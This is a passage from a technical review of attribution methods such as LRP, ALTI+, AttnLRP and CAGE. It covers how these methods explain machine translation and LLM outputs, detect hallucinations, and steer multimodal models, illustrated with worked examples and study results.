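ALTI+ then multiplies the contributions along each path through the layers and adds the products. Suppose the first decoder layer takes 30% from the source and 70% from the prefix, and the second takes 40% directly from the source and 60% from the first layer. The source's total contribution is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%, and the prefix contributes the remaining 42%.

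This avoids the softmax problem, but ALTI+ shares some weaknesses with LRP variants. It sets negative contributions to zero, as the positive-only rule does. Like CP-LRP, it ignores the prefix's role in directing attention. It also explains the decoder's final representation rather than a particular word, so it can't show why a model ranked "sleeps" above "sleep".

On 508 sentence pairs, the contributions from one cross-attention layer had an alignment error rate of 38.8, compared with 47.7 for raw attention weights and 41.4 for the best earlier method. This error rate measures only the plausibility of the source contributions. Ferrando and colleagues also made a German–English model hallucinate by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. The source's share of the contributions fell sharply, as it had under LRP after a random prefix. In a model that covers 100 languages, the share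 was also much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction.

LRP and ALTI+ seem to disagree about the marker that ends the source sentence. In Voita and colleagues' LRP averages, this marker has more relevance than any other source token. ALTI+ assigns it almost none in cross-attention, even where its attention weight is large. Ferrando and colleagues think the model attends to the marker when it needs little information from the source, because the marker's value vectors are close to zero. Both results could be right, since the models and languages differ and ALTI+ measured one step while LRP measured the whole path, but averaging over many sentences doesn't account for the discrepancy.

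### Hallucinations that nobody forced

A random prefix makes a model behave strangely, but in ordinary hallucinations the model wrote the prefix itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, applied the same LRP rules to hallucinations of this kind. They misspelled, capitalised or inserted words in English sentences and collected about 2,200 cases where the Chinese translation changed completely. The source's share of the relevance was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in the original translations, by about 0.1.

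This contradicts the idea that a model hallucinates because it ignores the source, at least if relevance measures what it should. It also weakens the argument from agreement, because the low source share after random prefixes may reflect the odd prefixes rather than hallucination in general. The dropout results are unaffected, since they don't depend on a link between low source share and hallucination.

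Relevance did move differently in the two groups. In a normal translation, it shifts from one source word to another as the output proceeds, while in a hallucination it stays on much the same source words throughout. Xu and colleagues measured this by comparing the source relevance of neighbouring stretches of output. They trained a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters on this similarity and on the relevance of the first and last few source words. They then tested it on human-labelled hallucinations from unaltered sentences.

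The table gives the AUC, which is the percent chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't a hallucination. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50.

| Detector | German–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in LRP relevance | 91.4 | 96.5 |
| The same patterns in attention weights | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| LASER, which compares the meaning of source and translation | 89.5 | 75.3 |
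| XLM-R, a large model trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Without the similarity measure, the LRP detector's scores fell to 76.6 and 80.0. Hallucinations made up 45% and 27% of the two test sets, far more than in practice. Among 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the 20 translations that the detector ranked as most suspicious were real hallucinations.

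The gap between relevance and attention weights is good evidence that LRP extracts information about the computation that attention weights lack. It doesn't prove that the highlighted source words are the ones the model used, because a detector needs only a pattern that differs between good and bad translations.

On correct translations, the source maps changed from one output word to the next, so the mixing under the positive-only rule doesn't erase the differences between them in a Transformer of this size. The near-identical maps from the 2019 summariser may have been partly faithful, if its poor summaries arose in the same way as these hallucinations. This is only a possibility, since the summariser was an LSTM and its maps came from another rule.

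Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion about the source's share in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*. They used ALTI+ on 3,415 professionally annotated German–English translations, 323 of which were hallucinations. Using a low source share to detect translations completely detached from the source gave an AUC of 98.7, compared with 93.5 for the probability that the model gave its own translation. For all hallucinations, the two methods were nearly level, at 84.9 and 83.0. Dale and colleagues suggest that this is because they averaged the source's share over the whole translation, so a few invented words have little effect.

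They also used the score to repair translations. For 200 sentences, they generated alternatives and chose the one with the highest source share. Human annotators judged 49% of the chosen translations correct, compared with 20% of the originals, and the number of hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3. Selecting for source share accounts for only part of this improvement, because generating alternatives also contributed.

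Xu and colleagues found a higher source share and Dale and colleagues a lower one, perhaps because they used different measures or studied different kinds of hallucination. Running LRP and ALTI+ on the same translations would help show which explanation is right. Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ because LRP needs more computation.

Both papers also cover few languages. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) annotated translations in 18 directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair mostly do not hold across these directions. *OTTAWA* (2024) uses these annotations to compare ALTI with other detectors and reports 2,865 examples, fewer than 200 per direction.

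### Large language models as translators

Many translation systems are now decoder-only language models, which read the source as part of a prompt. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to Llama 2 and to Tower, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation. The prompts contained five example translations before the source text. As in the older models, the prefix contributed more as it grew, and the source contributed less towards the end. This is the main trend of the LRP study, found with a different method and architecture, but a measure that responded only to the length of the prefix might show it too.

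In one case Tower copied the translation from the first example word for word, and the source contributed only about a quarter as much as that example. This is close to a test with a known answer, because the output almost certainly came from the example.

Low source contribution detected Tower's completely detached hallucinations with an AUC of 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. For Llama 2 the AUC was 52.3, about the same as guessing. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of the examples, while Llama 2's were not. Low source contribution therefore seems to identify copying from the examples rather than hallucination in general.

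Researchers have also averaged AttnLRP relevance over translations by language models. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), which studies gender-neutral translation, counts how often each part of the prompt appears among the ten highest scores. It leaves out the source tokens when explaining the translation, because they always contribute most and would obscure the rest. The analysis therefore can't repeat the comparison of source and prefix, and it relies on others' reports that AttnLRP is faithful.

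Averages over a whole translation are also poorly suited to detecting the mistakes that newer models make. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026), Vasileva and Sim, who work for a commercial translation provider, describe fluent translations with just a word or two added. An English sentence mentioned "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation added that the program was North Korea's. Suppose the source's share is 0.6 for ordinary words and 0.2 for two invented ones in a translation of 20 words. The average is 0.56, which would hardly stand out.

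Vasileva and Sim instead look for runs of two or three translated words with no counterpart in the source, since their evaluation has no access to the translator's internals. This misses single added words and flags some legitimate additions. Computing relevance for each output word might catch what both approaches miss, but it would require reliable maps of single predictions, and averaging was meant to avoid that requirement.

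## What a map explains when the output is long

A map explains one number, usually the logit of one output token. Readers of a summary or a chatbot's answer usually want to know where a sentence or the whole answer came from. Researchers must therefore choose which numbers to explain, how to combine the maps, and what to do with relevance that falls on the model's own earlier words. These choices can change which input words appear most important.

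### Combining the maps of many tokens

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes an AttnLRP map for the logit of each output token, averages the signed maps, and keeps only the relevance of the prompt. Averaging ranks the input words in the same order as summing, because it only divides each total by the number of output tokens. CP-LRP and AttnLRP maps are additive, so one backward pass from the sum of all the logits gives the same result as summing the maps from a separate pass for each logit.

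Signed relevance can cancel when it is summed over output tokens. If "not" has a relevance of 3 for one output token and −3 for another, its total is zero, the same as for a word the model did not use. Tuckey and colleagues avoided this in 2019 by averaging absolute values. Their method requires a separate map for every output token, and the average no longer shows whether a word counted for or against the output.

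*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) instead explains the log-probability of the whole output, which is the sum of the logarithms of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose "sleeps" has a probability of 0.75 and "sleep" has 0.25. The gradient of the log-probability of "sleeps" is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for its own logit and −0.25 for the logit of "sleep". An LRP pass from this log-probability therefore gives the map for the difference between the two logits, scaled by 0.25. If "sleeps" had a probability of 0.99, the scale would be 0.01. Tokens with a probability near 1 therefore add little to the map for the whole output, whereas they can dominate a map for the sum of logits.

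Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much a map depends on which output number it explains, using 120 questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. The rankings of the prompt tokens for the logit and the log-probability of the same token had a correlation of only 0.57. For the log-probability and the plain probability, the correlation was 0.47. Nguyen used integrated gradients, so these figures don't apply directly to LRP, but the example with "sleeps" suggests that LRP's combined maps would also change with the number explained.

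One can also keep the maps separate. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) computes one row of LRP scores per output token, stacks the rows into a matrix, and uses the matrix to look for hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. It cites conservation as a reason to consider the scores faithful, but conservation doesn't establish that they are.

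Grouping neighbouring tokens is a compromise. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that nearby output tokens had similar attribution patterns, but that the patterns changed substantially over longer stretches. The 2019 summariser's maps, by contrast, were nearly identical throughout. If the 2026 finding holds generally, a map for each sentence loses less information than one map for the whole answer.

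The test also has to match the number that the map explains. For a map of a whole output, Nguyen recommends changing the prompt and then measuring the probability of the original output. Tuckey and colleagues instead let their model write a new summary. Once one word of that summary differs, every later word also depends on a different prefix, so the result mixes the effect of deleting words from the prompt with the effect of the summary's new words.

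### Relevance on the model's own words

Nguyen's main example is a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." Integrated gradients assigns most of the attribution for "noir" to "Le chien est". This is reasonable as an explanation of the next token, because those words help determine what can follow. But someone asking which English word led to "noir" is looking for "black". Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to treat high attribution on the model's own words as evidence that the prompt didn't matter.

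Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the map for it highlights the summary words just before it and hardly anything in the article. The article may still have contributed to the mistake, because a confusing passage in it may have led the model to write those earlier words. In that case, a developer should look at that passage rather than change how the model generates text.

Even in short answers, the model's own tokens receive a large share of the attribution. Across Nguyen's 120 questions, they received 29%, counted by absolute size, and the question received 25%. The system prompt, which contains general instructions, received 10%, and markers that structure the chat received the other 36%. For longer outputs, *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* found that the prompt dominated at early and middle positions while the share of the generated text grew steadily, much as the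 prefix's share grew in translation.

The simplest remedy is to report only the prompt's scores. Nguyen did this with integrated gradients by holding the generated words fixed, which changed the ranking of the prompt tokens (the correlation with the original ranking was 0.63). With LRP, the prompt tokens would keep their scores and order, because a single backward pass gives every token its relevance and the remedy only hides some of those scores. The remedy doesn't recover the prompt's influence through earlier output. For example, the backward pass for "noir" stops at "chien", which is an input to that step, although the model chose "chien" because of the prompt.

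Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, carry this relevance back to the prompt. Their method, CAGE, works with any attribution method that scores both the prompt and the earlier output. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that each output token's shares add up to 1. The total share of prompt token i in output token t is then:

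C(t, i) = A(t, i) + Σₛ A(t, s) × C(s, i)

Here A(t, i) is the direct share, and s runs over the output tokens before t.

Suppose a prompt asks what Ann pays for 3 pears and 4 plums at 2 euros each, and the model writes "7 pieces, so 14". In the map for "7", "3" and "4" each have a relevance of 5, so each has a share of 0.5. In the map for "14", "7" has a relevance of 6, "2" has 4 and "plums" has −2, so their shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Among the numbers in the prompt, only "2" has any relevance in this second map. If we divide the 0.6 share of "7" using the map for "7", "3" and "4" get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 each. The shares of "3", "4" and "2" are then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which explains the calculation much better.

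The same procedure can make a map less useful. Suppose the direct shares for "noir" are 0.5 for "chien", 0.3 for "black" and 0.2 for "dog", and those for "chien" are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "black". Carrying the share for "chien" back to the input words gives "dog" 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and "black" 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The model may have used "chien" only to choose the masculine form "noir" over "noire", but "dog" now appears to be the main reason for a word that means "black".

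Setting negative scores to zero also means the map can't show that a word counted against the output, as with LRP's positive-only rule. Walker and Ewetz do it because negative values would make the totals unstable and flip signs as they pass from token to token. Repeated averaging may also make the maps of late tokens in a long answer look alike, even if the model used different parts of the prompt for each. If a late token takes 80% of its relevance from earlier output, then 80% of its map of the prompt is an average of earlier tokens' maps.

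Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using three datasets that require several steps of reasoning or retrieval. CAGE improved the results by up to 40% on average, and by 134% in the best case, compared with adding up direct scores. This supports carrying relevance back when intermediate results matter. They describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence between tokens, not as a description of the model's internal computation.

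Other recent work avoids the problem by explaining a single token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) argues mainly that gradient-based methods miss influence when the output is locally flat but would change after a larger edit. On their own dataset, Pramanik and colleagues explain only the first token of each answer and compare HETA with nine rival methods, none of them LRP.

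### Why this token and not that one

The "noir" example would be easier to interpret with a contrastive target, which is the difference between the logits of two candidate words. With CP-LRP or AttnLRP, the map of this difference is one word's map minus the other's.

Suppose only two words matter when a translation model writes "sleeps", namely "cat" in the prefix and "dort" in the source:

| Candidate | Logit | Relevance of "cat" | Relevance of "dort" |
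|---|---|---|---|
| sleeps | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| sleep | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| eats | 3 | 4 | −1 |

The contrastive map for "sleeps" minus "sleep" gives 3 to "cat" and 0 to "dort", so the prefix explains the singular ending. The map for "sleeps" minus "eats" gives 0 to "cat" and 6 to "dort", so the source explains the meaning. The ordinary map for "sleeps" gives 4 to "cat" and 5 to "dort" and doesn't separate these reasons. A contrastive map is clearer, but it depends on the chosen alternative, and in a long answer someone has to choose one for every token of interest.

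*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* shows how hard this can be with real mistakes. The researchers collected failures by small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and long tasks with tools (GAIA2). Four language models proposed the first wrong token in each output, and people checked the proposals. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would put the model back on a correct path, and required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1.

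Only 17% to 41% of the failures gave a usable pair of tokens. The most common reason was that replacing any one token did not fix the output, which ruled out 67% of the failures on IFEval and 68% on GAIA2. A mistake spread over several sentences may have no single token where a different choice would have avoided it.

The researchers analysed 57 usable failures from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2 in more detail. The AttnLRP map of the input seemed to explain the mistake in 34 of them but not in the other 23. If a fifth of all failures are usable and the map helps with three in five of those, it helps with about one failure in eight. Following relevance through the model's layers explained some of the remaining cases, but many mathematical mistakes stayed unexplained. In one, the model had correctly begun the value of 1.0175 to the 20th power as 1.4, but wrote the next digit as 0 instead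 of 1. A map of the input tokens can't show how the model did the multiplication.

The most common pattern among the explained failures was too little relevance on an important word. Asked to write a travel plan without commas, the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The researchers compared the comma with "and". The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative relevance in this model, while in a larger model it clearly received some.

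This diagnosis is plausible, but it relies on people's judgement of whether a map explains a failure. Before they had discussed their categories, the two annotators agreed on this in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They agreed in 88% of cases on a later set of programming failures.

Relevance roughly adds up to the logit difference, so it has to become more negative when a model starts to prefer the correct token. The researchers found that relevance became more negative in larger models, which made fewer of these mistakes, and took this as evidence of a real improvement in how the models used the prompt. But only the way relevance divides between the instruction and the other text can add evidence about how the models improved.

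In the masking test where the two LRP variants performed about equally, the researchers counted how many of the most relevant tokens they had to mask before the model stopped preferring the wrong token. They had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. Masking worked every time with both LRP variants and in 96.7% of cases with gradients. The gap between LRP and gradients is convincing, but the test had no random ranking as a control, and a model that stops preferring one wrong token may still not give the right answer.

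The choice of alternative had only a modest effect on which tokens were most relevant. For each of 12 failures, the researchers tried three other pairs of tokens, and on average about 7.5 of the ten most relevant tokens stayed the same.

### When the model already knows the answer

A passage in the prompt can support an answer that the model would have given anyway. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page that correctly says a command works in an old version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, removing the page doesn't change the answer, so a method that scores passages by removing them gives the page a low score. A user who wants a citation still needs the page. Trinh and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies what affected the output,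 from corroborative attribution, which identifies what supports it.

They tested this by further training three language models on cybersecurity documents. They then built 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three from documents held out of training. The test covered four attribution methods (ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM) but not LRP.

The methods ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training, with an overlap between the two rankings of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues treat this as a fault, because a passage that supports the answer does so whatever the model knows. But the training changed the model, so a ranking that is faithful in the counterfactual sense of "uses" may need to change too. The low overlap is a problem for choosing citations, but it doesn't necessarily mean the methods were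 wrong about what the model relied on.

They also tested whether the scores could reveal which passages contained knowledge already in the model. The best result was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5. A passage could score low either because it was irrelevant or because the model already contained its information.

LRP doesn't remove text, so it might behave differently. If the model reads a familiar fact from a passage, the passage can receive relevance even though the model could have answered without it, as each mention of Lisbon did under CP-LRP. But LRP can't separate knowledge in the prompt from knowledge in the model either. Apart from what the biases absorb, it divides the whole logit among the input tokens and doesn't assign a separate share to the weights. If a model answers "Lisbon" from memory to a question about Portugal's capital, the relevance goes to the question, probably to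 "Portugal" and "capital". When a model is given documents, a map of its answer may therefore highlight the question because the model answered from memory, or because the question directed it to the right passage. Comparing the logit with and without the documents could help distinguish these cases, but researchers have not yet run LRP on questions like those of Trinh and colleagues.

### Using relevance to change the output

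Some researchers use relevance to change what a model writes. *Explain and Improve* (2020) applied LRP to models that write image captions, giving relevance to every pixel and every earlier caption word, and used it to fine-tune those models. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP while the model is writing and leave its weights unchanged. Their models receive images or sound as well as text, and such models sometimes describe things that aren't there. Allouche and Keshet found that text received most of the relevance.

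Their method is called LIME, like the older method that masks random words, but the two are unrelated. Before the model chooses each token, LIME adjusts the keys and values in its attention layers in a few small steps to reduce this quantity:

−average over image tokens i of log(exp(Rᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(Rₖ ÷ τ)) + λ × D

Rᵢ is the relevance of token i, k runs over all the input tokens, and τ and λ are constants. The first part falls as relevance moves from the text to the image. D measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and including it limits the change. LIME discards the adjustments after each token.

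On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, the average accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5 rose from 79.83% to 87.89%, compared with 87.00% for the best rival method. When the model wrote captions, the share of sentences that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 52% to 42.7%. The share of real objects it mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%, so part of the improvement in its captions may come from naming fewer objects.

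Any adjustment of this kind will raise the image's relevance, because that is what it optimises. To check whether relevance had anything to do with the better answers, Allouche and Keshet ran the same procedure with other targets, on questions where the object was present:

| Adjustment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| Raise the relevance of a random set of tokens | 83.35% |
| Raise the relevance of all image tokens | 90.44% |
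| Lower the relevance of all image tokens | 82.65% |
| Raise the relevance of the tokens that show the object | 92.12% |
| Lower the relevance of the tokens that show the object | 79.82% |

This is better evidence than a rise in accuracy alone. Lowering relevance on the object did more damage than lowering it on the whole image, as one would expect if relevance identifies the part of the image the model needs. The random set had no effect, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the gain.

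But the random control is weaker than it seems. It drew as many tokens as the image has, which is 576 in LLaVA-1.5. A short question contains far fewer, so most of the random set must have been image tokens. It differed from the successful version mainly by also raising the relevance of most of the text, so the gain may come largely from weakening the text. Also, the correct answer to every question in this test was "yes", so an adjustment that made the model say "yes" more often would score well. This can't fully explain the gain on the full benchmark, which includes questions about absent objects, but Allouche and Keshet report the control experiments only for objects that were present.

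A successful intervention shows that changing the model to raise certain relevance scores also improves its answers, but not that the original scores were right. Suppose a map gives the image 10% of the relevance when its real influence is 40%. An adjustment that raises the first figure could easily raise the second too, improving the answers even though the map was badly wrong about the image's share. The same holds for individual tokens, since the adjustment acts on hundreds of them at once and can help if their scores point in roughly the right direction on average. Running the same optimisation with gradient × input or attention weights in place of AttnLRP would show whether the gain depends on LRP's rules. Allouche and Keshet compared LIME with other ways of reducing hallucinations, some based on attention, but not with these variants.
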